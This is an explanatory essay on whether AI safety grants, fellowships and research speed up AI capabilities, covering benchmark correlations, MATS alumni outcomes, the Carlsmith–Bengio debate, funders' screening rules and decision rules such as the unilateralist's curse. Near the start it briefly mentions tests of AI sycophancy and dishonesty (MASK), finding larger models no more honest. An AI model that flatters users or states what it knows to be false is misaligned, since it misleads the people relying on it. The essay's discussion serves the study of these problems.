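| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in story games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |

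A developer could therefore raise its scores on the first few tests just by training a bigger model, and advertise this as safety progress. More capable models did worse at resisting sycophancy, so researchers cannot count on bigger models to fix that problem. The method also reflected poorly on earlier work by one of its authors, Hendrycks, who had led the development of ETHICS.

These correlations show whether more capable models get better safety scores. They are easy to misread as measures of capability spillover, which is the effect of safety work on capabilities. A method could raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making the model smarter, even though scores on that test correlate with capability across models. Another method could make models less sycophantic and also much more popular with customers. For a funder, a high correlation is mainly a sign that ordinary AI progress may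 bring the same improvement without the grant.

The figures are also imprecise. With 26 models, the plausible range is about 30 to 82 per cent for Chatbot Arena and about −8 to 65 per cent for Discrim-Eval, and both ranges include the 40 per cent threshold. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because many of the models came from the same few families. The strongest models in the study, such as Llama-3 70B, are also far behind those of 2026, and a test that tracked capability then may no longer do so.

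Some researchers have used the idea to design better tests. In 2025 Ren, Mazeika, Hendrycks and others published MASK, a test of whether a model states something it has elsewhere indicated is false. They found that larger models knew more but were not more honest. An older test that counted every wrong answer as dishonest would not have shown this.

### Where the graduates go

Graduates of safety-funded training programmes may also end up improving capabilities. One such programme, MATS, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes and published the results that year in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. Of the 72 who replied, 78 per cent were working on alignment or on ways to control AI, including 29 per cent who did so independently. The report mentions three alumni, about 4 per cent of replies, who chose "working/interning on AI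 capabilities". Others quote a breakdown from the same survey that puts the figure at 1.4 per cent, which would be one person. At least one of the three mentioned alignment as well as pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so the categories overlap.

Either figure is small, but only 46 per cent of alumni replied. About 85 people did not reply, and those who had left the field had less reason to. The true share working on safety could be anywhere from about 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents did, to about 90 per cent, if all of them did, and is almost certainly well inside that range. A later analysis, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, found that 50 to 80 per cent or more of respondents in each group worked for AI safety organisations. According to the analysis, its results are strongly biased towards alumni who are still engaged with the field. Its category of safety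 organisations also includes for-profit companies, so some respondents might have counted Anthropic.

To avoid the low response rates of surveys, one person checked the public profiles of more than 600 participants in nine fellowships, including MATS and several that train people for policy work or journalism. This person estimated that about 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. However, a job title such as "research engineer" reveals little about someone's actual work. The share may also be higher among graduates of the technical fellowships, because the nine include non-technical ones.

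More than a fifth of the people in that sample had attended at least one other fellowship. If each programme counts the same person as its own success, the combined total will overstate the number of safety researchers trained. Critics make the same double-counting error if they blame every programme for one person's move into capabilities work.

*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers people who stayed on for further research after the main programme. Most had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. Within five months, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety and 17 per cent had not found a job. Judging by the percentages, the group had only about 18 people, so the next group's results could easily differ.

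Defenders of such programmes argue that losing some graduates to capabilities work is acceptable because safety has far fewer researchers. If 10,000 people worked on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a programme that sent 500 graduates to each would reduce the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. MATS's own survey found about 19 safety workers for every capabilities worker even on the higher count, so its effect on the ratio should be much better than in this example.

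This argument is good for someone who cares about differential progress, but weaker for someone who thinks any speed-up is dangerous, because the programme in the example also makes the capabilities workforce 5 per cent larger. In both cases, the gain depends on what the graduates would have done otherwise. Safety benefits if MATS leads a programmer to join an AI company's safety team instead of its product team, but suffers if a mathematician who would have stayed in academia takes the course and then moves into training larger models.

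Surveys of graduates cannot distinguish these cases. MATS could learn more by also following up applicants it narrowly rejected, who are probably similar to those it narrowly accepted. If 10 per cent of the rejected group and 5 per cent of the accepted group later worked on capabilities, the programme would seem to draw people away from that work. The opposite result would be worrying, even if most graduates worked on safety.

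Even with perfect data, people could still disagree about how to count graduates who work on a frontier AI company's safety team. Coefficient presents them as a success, but some critics think their work helps the company move faster.

### Carlsmith's case for joining

In late 2025, researcher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy after nearly seven years to help decide what character and values Anthropic should give Claude. At Open Philanthropy, he had led a team that investigated how much was at stake in advanced AI. His essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) gives so many arguments against the move that one reader called it a full justification for not working at Anthropic.

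Carlsmith puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future at 10 per cent or more. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try. But he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. His reasons are similar to Dario Amodei's reasons for keeping a careful company at the frontier. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that this comparison can mislead, because if Anthropic didn't exist, its staff would be doing something else, perhaps something useful.

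Carlsmith does not think his decision depends on whether Anthropic is good overall. In his view, someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect to add to the harm by default, but a particular job can be an exception. He believes that some people doing safety work at companies worse than Anthropic are right to be there. He also thinks parts of the safety community have been too scrupulous about safety work that might speed up AI, though he sees arguments on both sides.

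Carlsmith does concede that too many of the field's best people may already be at Anthropic, and that he makes this worse by joining. To protect his freedom to speak, he and Anthropic agreed that he needs its approval only for what he writes about his work there. He wrote the essay partly so that people wouldn't take his move as full approval of the company. This is a sensible response to the endorsement effect, and more than most early investors in Anthropic did, but far more people will hear that he joined than will read his reasons.

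Carlsmith's Anthropic shares are a harder problem. He plans to live in a way that would let him leave the company comfortably even if they lost their value. A reader asked why Carlsmith would accept shares at all when his evaluation of Claude might suggest that further training or release was unsafe. He acknowledged that some risk to his judgement remained, but he could have removed much of it by turning the shares down.

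### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, gave nearly the opposite advice a year later. In October 2026 he published an open letter in Transformer to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work, under the headline *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Bengio argues that safety teams are not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, partly because safety work can conflict with a company's main aim of "making the next model easier to ship". He rejects the claim that each company must win because the others would be worse. He says he played down the risks for years so that he could keep doing work he loved, and he suspects that people at AI companies now do the same. He concedes that people at these companies have far more information and resources than outsiders.

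He has an interest in the outcome because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and needs staff. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but a researcher should compare a specific job at LawZero with a specific one at Anthropic rather than assume the nonprofit does more good.

The letter followed several public departures. Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was unusual because senior colleagues who stayed at the company publicly supported his warning. Hiscott and Hendrycks write in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026) that attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and that company leaders' calls for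 a slowdown helped sustain it.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes good people who stay because they feel trapped, though they are terrified of what they are building. They fear that less careful people will take their company's place if it stops, and that they may take part in enormous harm if it continues. Benton moved to METR because he thinks governments will not restrain AI companies as long as only insiders can see what is happening.

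These departures support both sides. Coxon and Benton could help the public more once they had left, but people listened to them because they had worked at Anthropic. If safety-minded people had never joined, nobody could have given such warnings from experience. Later resignations will probably attract less attention unless many people leave together, which would also make them much harder to replace.

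Staff who speak up without resigning may not be safe either. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that three former safety researchers accused the company of dismissing them for warning about AI's dangers. OpenAI denied the accusation the day after Bengio's letter appeared. If the researchers are right, Carlsmith's case for joining is harder to apply to OpenAI, because much of an insider's value comes from being able to object.

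Carlsmith and Bengio reach different conclusions, but both think that AI companies are taking unacceptable risks and that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely. They disagree mainly about whether one more safety researcher makes a company more careful or just helps it release its next model. The history of RLHF shows that the same work can do both. Bengio's advice is therefore most persuasive for people whose work mainly makes models easier to sell, and least persuasive for those who test models for dangerous behaviour and can publish what they find.

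## What funders say they screen for

A funder has to decide whether to pay for a method or a training course before anyone knows which AI companies will use it. Several safety-motivated funders have published rules for screening for harm at that stage. The rules are usually a sentence or two long, and the people who apply them rely mostly on their own judgement.

### Written rules against faster AI

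The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) is run by a team that previously made grants under the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on catastrophic risks. ARM Fund has one of the plainest screening rules. *Our grantmaking process* says the managers try to reject proposals with "a sufficiently high probability of large downside risks", because bad grants can do active harm. They are particularly worried about "significantly faster AI progress", which would leave less time to prepare.

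The managers decide what counts as "sufficiently" and "significantly". A project that would make advanced AI arrive an hour sooner would presumably pass, as would each of a hundred similar projects.

When Coefficient Giving offered $8 million to $10 million for AI tools that make forecasts or support sound reasoning, it wrote that such projects might speed up capabilities by "generating useful training data or by incentivizing benchmark-climbing". It went ahead because the sums were modest and the projects would apply models to particular tasks instead of improving the underlying models. It also thought the tools would help make models more transparent and truthful. It tried to word the funding call to avoid encouraging skills "with agentic or deceptive potential".

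The point about scale is reasonable, since Coefficient expected typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. But parts of the call seem to conflict with the warning. Coefficient invited projects that generate large sets of questions for training AI forecasters, and it hoped that public scores for truthfulness would start "a race to the top among AI developers". Competing on those scores is also benchmark-climbing, though towards a quality that Coefficient wants. Coefficient judged proposals mainly on their chance of success and their effect on important decisions, so it seems to have weighed the danger once for the whole call rather than for each project. In February 2026 it announced that it was winding down its forecasting fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals than planned.

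The US National Science Foundation (NSF) went further in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The programme excluded projects that would make AI safer mainly as "a downstream effect" of better scores on standard measures of performance. For example, a driverless car that recognises objects more accurately will hit fewer pedestrians, but a team that proposed only to raise its accuracy could not apply.

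Someone online described this as a ban on research with a large capability spillover, but another reader objected that the wording is much weaker. The wording excludes work that makes AI safer merely by making it less incompetent. It would still allow a project that improves a model's awareness of its own situation, or one that produces insights into how models work that are more useful for capabilities than for safety.

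NSF's rule covers how a project makes AI safer, but not what else the project might do. RLHF would probably have passed, since it was a new way to control a model and slightly lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard tests. NSF later funded a Harvard project on mathematically grounded checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT. This is clearly safety work, but a company selling a chatbot would also want it.

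The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on the safety of groups of AI agents, has a stricter rule. Its *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes any project whose main contribution is a system that does a task better, if the safety analysis is secondary or comes afterwards. Such work is out of scope "regardless of framing", so applicants can't make capabilities research eligible by relabelling it. But a real safety project that also greatly advances capabilities could still qualify, because its main contribution would be to safety.

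The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for Jaan Tallinn and other donors, does not list speeding up AI as a ground for exclusion in its general information for 2026 applicants, but refers them to Tallinn's priorities. By default, SFF requires grantees to release all their intellectual property under open licences. This helps other safety researchers, but it could also increase spillover because any AI company can use the results. SFF makes exceptions, and gives the example of hardware that reveals tampering, which might work less well if its design were public. The same reasoning could justify an exception for results that would speed up AI.

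### How sure a grantmaker can be

In an online discussion, a potential donor to the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that they would have given $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not worried that AI safety was a front for advancing AI capabilities. A grantmaker at the fund replied that nobody could promise the donation would do good, and doubted that any project meant to improve the long-term future could have more than about a 60 or 70 per cent chance of doing so. The grantmaker later called these figures very rough and thought anything from just over 50 to 90 per cent was defensible.

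The doubt comes from the number of steps between a grant and its effect. For example, a grant to study a fault in one kind of model helps only if the researcher finds something, a company uses the finding, and the company gains more in safety than in capabilities.

The grantmaker's answer was to make many bets that are each slightly favourable. If a fund makes 100 independent grants of equal importance and each has a 60 per cent chance of doing good, the good ones have a 97 per cent chance of outnumbering the bad. But the grantmaker added that, in practice, one very harmful grant could outweigh all the others, and many grants rest on the same beliefs, so they could turn out badly together.

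The fund also had not tracked its harmful grants well enough to name its ten worst, though it was working on this. Without such a list, a fund can't tell whether its screen rejects the right proposals.

Another evaluator of the fund's AI safety grants thought the donor was worrying about the wrong thing. The evaluator believed that nearly all the capability advances from the safety community came from people who had set out to improve capabilities, with RLHF as the main exception, so spillover from ordinary safety research was probably small by comparison. The evaluator also suspected that a shortage of grants sends more researchers to AI companies, and knew people who were interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams because they could find no other secure job close to safety.

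Both evaluators had an interest in defending the fund, but the second one's argument fits the largest cases well, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic improved AI deliberately. A screen only for side effects of research would miss an applicant who plans to build more capable AI and believes this will make the world safer. The point about jobs also means that rejecting a proposal has risks, because the rejected researcher will do something else.

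### Backlash, false reassurance and bad research

ARM Fund also tries to avoid contributing to "safety-washing", work that makes dangerous AI look safe and so leads people to stop worrying. It compares this to greenwashing. For example, a company could use a good result on a weak safety test to reassure regulators, even if the test didn't make any model more capable. ARM Fund is also wary of applicants who might commit academic fraud or make the field hostile to open debate.

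The grants that grantmakers told 80,000 Hours they regretted did harm in other ways. They funded advocacy that provoked a political backlash and research that discredited a promising approach. A clumsy campaign can turn politicians against a law they might otherwise have supported, and a poor study can persuade other researchers that an idea has failed when nobody has tested it properly. This harm is easy to miss because it consists of laws that are never passed and research that is never done.

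Others in the online discussion suggested more ways a safety grant could do harm. It might support a researcher whose behaviour drives others out of the field, or draw people away from better ideas. It might also prevent a small accident that would have frightened governments into acting. A funder can investigate the first risk but can't sensibly screen for the last, because almost any successful safety work might prevent such an accident.

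The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker who gave the 60 or 70 per cent figure had warned colleagues about risks in several proposals, but possibly none of the warnings concerned capabilities. They were more often about harm to other people or a lack of professional integrity. One reason is that grantmakers often learn of these problems through private information that their colleagues may not have, whereas anybody who understands the research can judge a risk to capabilities by reading the proposal.

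SFF seems to have become much more concerned about political harm in 2026. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oliver Habryka, who helped design SFF's grant process, told Chen that SFF had suddenly blocked fast-track grants to all advocacy groups. About 25 organisations had been counting on the money, and Habryka guessed that the block had delayed $3 million to $10 million. He also said that SFF permanently bans applicants for anything resembling a call for violence, even a joke by a fictional character, and he feared the rule would discourage legitimate speech. Habryka was planning a competing platform, so he had a reason to stress SFF's faults.

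The block delayed funding for advocacy but did not end it. The campaign group PauseAI Global received recommendations for about $1.5 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, including $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, according to the fund.

A funder that screens strictly for only political backlash or only capabilities advances will tend to move its money towards projects that risk the other. A group that campaigns to stop AI development is very unlikely to advance capabilities but may well provoke a backlash, while a low-profile laboratory project carries little political risk but may produce something that AI companies want.

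### From proposal to payment

80,000 Hours describes how grantmakers usually assess a proposal. A single call can bring in 500 projects, and one grantmaker first looks for the quickest reason to say no. Staff in some other areas of charity estimate how much good each dollar would do, but AI safety grantmakers mostly use "personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with your peers" and the results of similar grants. They save calculations for narrower questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will pass.

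Applicants have a reason to present themselves well, so grantmakers also ask people who have worked closely with them and neutral experts who can judge their work. 80,000 Hours describes an applicant, based on several real cases, whose last project collapsed because they screamed at their staff. The applicant has since taken anger management training and gets on with a new team. The grantmaker has to decide how much the old behaviour still matters, and how to monitor the applicant if the grant goes ahead.

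A grantmaker who has doubts can pay for only part of the work, promise more money if the team reaches certain milestones, or offer to support the same people on a different project. Paying for only part could limit spillover. For example, a funder could support a test of AI agents but not the development of a better agent to take it. 80,000 Hours does not mention conditions on who sees the results before publication. Those would be more useful when the main risk is that an AI company will learn something from the results.

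Most applicants never find out why a funder turned them down. Coefficient warned in its forecasting call that it would usually give no feedback on rejected proposals. This saves time, but an applicant rejected as potentially harmful can then approach another funder without the applicant or the new funder knowing about the concern. 80,000 Hours advises grantmakers to consider whether others have already passed over a proposal for good reasons.

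Some funders know things that others don't. In the comments on his post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), Luke Muehlhauser wrote that he had specific information that made him doubt some recipients of SFF's recent grants. One reader suggested that Coefficient share more of what it knows with SFF. When legal or public-relations concerns stopped the Long-Term Future Fund from making grants that its managers liked, one manager tried to introduce the most promising applicants to other funders. Such introductions help if the first funder was too cautious, but they weaken the screening if its concern was justified.

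### Who can stop a grant

At ARM Fund, one manager writes an assessment and scores the proposal from −5 to +5. The other managers can then read the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Suppose three managers give 5, 5 and 4, and a fourth gives −3 because the project might speed up AI. The average is 2.75, so the grant passes if the threshold is 2.5 but not if it is 3. Other reviewers then check matters such as charity law, and almost all approved grants pass. A manager who expects serious harm therefore has to persuade colleagues at the scoring stage.

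A sceptic has even less power to stop a grant at SFF. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses "speculators", who first decide which applicants get a fast-track grant. More than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Evaluators called "recommenders" must then at least skim every application that got one, but don't have to evaluate it fully. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that each recommender enters figures for how much good more money would do at each organisation. Tallinn enters figures for how far he wants to defer to each recommender, and software combines both sets of figures to suggest grant amounts.

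This system lets a few enthusiasts fund something that others don't value. In 2025 Yudkowsky's institute received a recommendation for $1.61 million, of which $1.56 million came from a group of three recommenders. The six recommenders in the main group contributed $46,000, and the other three contributed nothing. The system helps unusual projects that a committee would reject, but a recommender who fears harm has no direct way to block a grant.

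At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), only people above the recommenders can block a grant. "Funders always have final say," according to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. SFF's operating company can also refuse to handle a grant, most likely because it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits.

In 2026 the company asked a panel of outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). The panel's opinions are not binding, though the company had first given recommenders and speculators the impression that it could veto grants, which the company later corrected as a miscommunication. The company expects to refuse more grants and consult the panel more often if AI makes the world more chaotic.

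The panel consists of active organisations, which know the field but may compete with the applicants. Four of the nine allowed SFF to name them. Three of those four, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, received recommendations for a total of about $2.4 million in SFF's 2026 main round, including pledges to match other donations. SFF keeps the organisations' opinions confidential so that they can speak freely, but this means applicants can't tell whether a rival objected to their grant.

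Coefficient's grantmakers usually need approval from senior staff. Donors can also overrule a funder's staff, and Good Ventures once stopped funding some of the areas Open Philanthropy worked on. Donors may provide an extra check this way, but 80,000 Hours notes that they typically know less about the field than the staff do and care more about whether a grant excites them.

### Friends, colleagues and former employers

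AI safety is a small field, so evaluators often know the applicants. In answer to *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund described a shared spreadsheet where managers voted on applications, suggested amounts and flagged possible conflicts. The fund's general rule was mainly about direct financial ties, but *Draft of a COI policy for the Long Term Future Fund* proposed covering a wider range of conflicts. A rule about money alone would not have covered Karnofsky's known ties to OpenAI's staff in 2017, which were personal.

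SFF's recommenders declare their conflicts of interest before discussions begin and vote on how to treat them, according to someone who has taken part. A recommender with a conflict may answer questions about an organisation but otherwise stays out of the discussion and cannot recommend money for it. The participant thought this hurt applicants less than one might expect, because another recommender could still support them.

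NSF had the strictest rule, which barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking any part in proposals, even by collaborating unpaid or writing letters of support. NSF could do this because it can draw on reviewers from across American computer science. A small safety fund that excluded everyone with a personal connection to an applicant might have no reviewers left who understood the proposal.

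### About fifty people

Muehlhauser's post was a recruitment appeal. He wrote that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Some of his past hires came straight from university. A commenter estimated that the whole field had about 50 full-time grantmakers, perhaps slightly more.

The table shows how much money each person handles as a result. The figure for the field is the total that the seven largest funders expect to give in 2026, and it includes some money twice.

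| Who decides | Money | Number of people | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF recommenders, 2025 | $34.3m | 12, part-time | $2.9m |
| SFF recommenders, 2026 main round | $63.6m | 12 planned, part-time | $5.3m |
| A new Coefficient grantmaker's first year | $30m to $100m | 1 | $30m to $100m |
| The whole field, 2026 | $1.76bn | About 50, full-time | $35m |

SFF's figures are much lower because its recommenders work for only a month or two. An evaluator who allocates $5.3 million in two months is allocating money at a rate of about $32 million a year, close to the average for the field. SFF had expected to distribute only $14 million to $28 million in its 2026 main round, so each recommender ended up responsible for at least twice as much as planned.

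Scott Alexander, a writer who has served as an SFF recommender, asked why Coefficient couldn't, like SFF, give more to organisations it already considered good. Muehlhauser replied that some of them could spend more, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and that his staff didn't have time to recheck every grantee's needs every few months. Another commenter asked whether funders should investigate less. Julian Hazell, who left Coefficient for the Astralis Foundation, answered that in his opinion funders were already accepting less rigorous investigations than a year earlier.

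Checking grants less carefully is riskier now that they are larger and AI is more capable. But delaying a grant also does harm if the money would have paid for useful safety work. Many grants are renewals for organisations the funder knows well, and it makes more sense to save time on those than on a new group whose research an AI company might want.

Outsiders could catch some mistakes if funders explained their decisions. Habryka thinks this has become harder because Coefficient's staff no longer publish their thinking as Karnofsky and Carlsmith once did. He also doubts Longview Philanthropy's approach, which he thinks depends on donors' personal trust. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post argued that Coefficient would learn more about careful grantmaking from a public review of its OpenAI grant than from hiring more people.

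Coefficient is also putting more effort into creating organisations itself. Its staff identify a gap, design a project to fill it and recruit a founder. This gives them more control over the project's aims than they would have with an outside proposal, and they could use that control to avoid spillover from the start. However, a grantmaker who has spent months on an idea and persuaded someone to leave a job for it is badly placed to judge whether it might do harm.

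A colleague outside the project could read each plan just to look for possible harm. If Coefficient gave out its planned $1 billion for 2026 in $1 million grants, spending a day on each would take between four and five people a full year. By Muehlhauser's lower estimate, those people could otherwise have given away about $135 million.

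## Rules of thumb for grants that might do harm

A colleague who reads plans for possible harm also needs a way to decide how much is too much. Grantmakers have borrowed several rules of thumb for this from economics and philosophy, but each works badly for some grants.

### Expected value

To work out a grant's expected value, a funder multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose a grant has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good, a 15 per cent chance of doing 30 units of harm, and otherwise changes nothing. The possible good adds 6 (0.6 × 10) and the possible harm takes away 4.5 (0.15 × 30), which leaves 1.5. If the chance of good stays the same but the chance of harm rises above 20 per cent, the total becomes negative and the funder should refuse. At 25 per cent, for example, the harm takes away 7.5 and the total is −1.5, although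 the grant is still more than twice as likely to help as to harm.

A funder can also reject a grant over a risk of harm even if its expected value stays positive. In its 2020 essay on AI governance, Open Philanthropy imagined a $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and no effect otherwise, so each expected unit costs $25,000. Adding a 20 per cent chance of an equally large harm doubles that cost to $50,000, and a funder with a limited budget may have better options.

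The rule's weakness is that few people can tell a 15 per cent chance of harm from a 25 per cent one. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, puts numbers on things whenever possible, but thinks most people are right not to, because their estimates are often "much worse than mere intuition". In 2017 Open Philanthropy could have made the estimated value of the OpenAI grant positive or negative by changing one guess about whether faster AI was harmful. Estimating is still worth doing because it makes the funder write down a figure for harm. Kim (2026), in *What’s wrong with grantmaking?*, lists a question that helps: "In what worlds is this project actively harmful?"

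### Hits-based giving

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that had a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he thought a funder should not mind that the second would usually fail. He suspected that much of the best philanthropy resembles the second grant. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation.

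His comparison works only because the failed grant does nothing, and his analogy with venture capital has the same weakness. Jeff Kaufman made this objection in a comment on a later essay about grantmaking. Austin Chen of Manifund replied that everything depends on how the good and bad outcomes are distributed, and gave two examples of 100 projects each. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing, so funding them all yields a net gain of 600. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, so funding them all yields a net loss of 1,000.

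Suppose a screen stops three-quarters of the harmful projects but also half of the good ones. In Chen's first example, it lowers the average result from 600 to 400, so the funder would do better without it. In the second, it turns a loss of 1,000 into a gain of 250. Chen's intuition is that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. That is plausible for small research grants, but less so for money given to AI developers, because a company important enough to do enormous good could also do enormous harm.

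As a safeguard, Karnofsky advised funders to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best, and to base their level of caution on the worst case. But several of his other principles remove protections against harm. He wanted few people to make each decision, preferred to support strong leaders with "no strings (or minimal strings) attached", and argued against putting extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. Barring friends from giving advice, he wrote, would exclude some of the people whose opinions he valued most, and a funder that depends on a few great successes needs their ideas. He proposed to limit the danger by telling decision-makers about such ties and consulting staff who had none.

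The following year's OpenAI grant fitted these principles closely, since it was general support and was based partly on advice from Karnofsky's housemates. Open Philanthropy disclosed those ties at the time, but according to a footnote later added to Karnofsky's essay, it stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with partner organisations in August 2017.

Hits-based giving needs only a small change. A funder can accept many failures, and skip some checks, when the worst outcome is wasted money. When the worst outcome is much worse, the grant needs an independent reviewer, even if its possible benefit is huge. Stein-Perlman uses a version of this test for small grants, which is to fund one that seems great if it is hard to imagine regretting it much more than wasting the money.

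### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful project may go ahead even if nearly every funder judges it correctly. Suppose ten funders consider the same harmful project, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. Each one refuses with probability 0.9, so all ten refuse with probability 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 0.35. The chance that at least one approves is therefore about 65 per cent. For N funders who each make this mistake with probability p, the chance is

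1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. It can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one landowner who thought a few would do little harm. Rabbits later ruined large areas of farmland.

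For real funders, 65 per cent is too high, because they don't make mistakes independently. They read the same research and ask the same people for references. If nine of the ten copied the first, the chance would be 10 per cent. But the number of funders matters even when each is careful. *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* records an argument that began when Kat Woods of Nonlinear announced a programme to show each application to more than 50 funders. If each of 50 had only a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, at least one would do so about 40 per cent of the time. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, warned Woods about the curse. In her experience, a substantial fraction of rejected applications seemed harmful on average, not just poor value.

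Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. One is for funders to share what they know before deciding, though they may still disagree afterwards. Another is for funders to accept a group decision even when they think it is wrong. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could settle the safety questions together. The pause held until a conference the following February, where they agreed on guidelines.

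The remaining remedy is for each funder to discount its own enthusiasm. A funder's approval makes a difference only if everybody else refuses, so the funder should ask how good the project is likely to be if everybody else has refused it. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but each of four people who could act should wait for an estimate of at least 1, the size of a typical error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the 65 per cent result applies only to people who ignore this reasoning. In its example, 15 people can each publish a risky paper, and each has a 75 per cent chance of judging it correctly. Someone who thinks publication would be good should then publish only about 15 per cent of the time. A foundation is unlikely to decide grants at random, but it can raise its standard when many others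 could pay for the same project.

Every group rule blocks some good projects that most people misjudge. The table shows the chance that a project goes ahead if ten funders decide independently. Each funder has a 10 per cent chance of approving the harmful project, 90 per cent for the obviously good one, and 30 per cent for the good but unusual one.

| Approvals needed | Harmful project | Obviously good project | Good but unusual project |
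|---|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | almost 100% | 97% |
| Two | 26% | almost 100% | 85% |
| Six | 0.01% | 99.8% | 5% |
| All ten | almost 0% | 35% | almost 0% |

If all ten must approve, each funder has a veto, and even the obviously good project usually fails because somebody wrongly objects. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example. A majority vote stops nearly all the harmful projects but also nearly all the unusual good ones. Requiring a second approval looks best here, since it prevents more than half of the harmful grants and loses only about one in eight of the unusual good ones. Coefficient Giving says its typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. That makes two approvals, but they are not independent if the second person relies on the investigator's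 account.

One participant in the discussion with Woods suggested sending each application to three randomly chosen funders and withholding it from the rest only if all three thought it harmful. This panel would seldom block a merely controversial project. If 30 per cent of funders would call a project harmful, the panel would block it less than 3 per cent of the time. But the panel is a weak defence against bad projects, because it would block a project that 80 per cent of funders would call harmful only about half the time.

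Bostrom and colleagues admit that their advice might have done harm in the past, because mavericks often made progress that most of their contemporaries opposed. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them would presumably have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds that people who act alone already risk punishment, lost funding and lost friends, so another reason to conform would mostly slow progress. It asks objectors to argue from specific harms instead. It is fair to ask the same of a funder who wants to stop someone else's grant, because the other funder can check a claim like "this could teach companies to train better agents" but can't do much with "others might disagree".

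### Proposals that others have turned down

A project that one funder rejects often goes to another. The second funder then faces adverse selection: the proposals still looking for money are worse on average than they appear, because other funders have already taken some of the good ones and refused others with good reason. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes proposals that the Long-Term Future Fund or another grantmaker had turned down, many of which were later funded elsewhere. One application used the right vocabulary and had some endorsements, but the fund's managers read it carefully and could not tell how the work differed from capabilities research. Some donors told a manager that they had paid for projects because they were sure the fund would, though in several cases the fund had already rejected them.

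Another funder's refusal can be strong evidence against a proposal. Suppose half of all proposals are good and each funder independently judges a proposal correctly 75 per cent of the time. A funder who likes a proposal should think it 75 per cent likely to be good. Learning that another funder has refused it lowers that to 50 per cent, and learning of a second refusal lowers it to 25 per cent.

This creates a difficulty for funders who want their money to make a difference. As Stein-Perlman notes, if other people could have paid for a project, a grant makes a difference only when none of them wanted to. The more certain a funder is that nobody else would pay, the more it should ask why others wouldn't.

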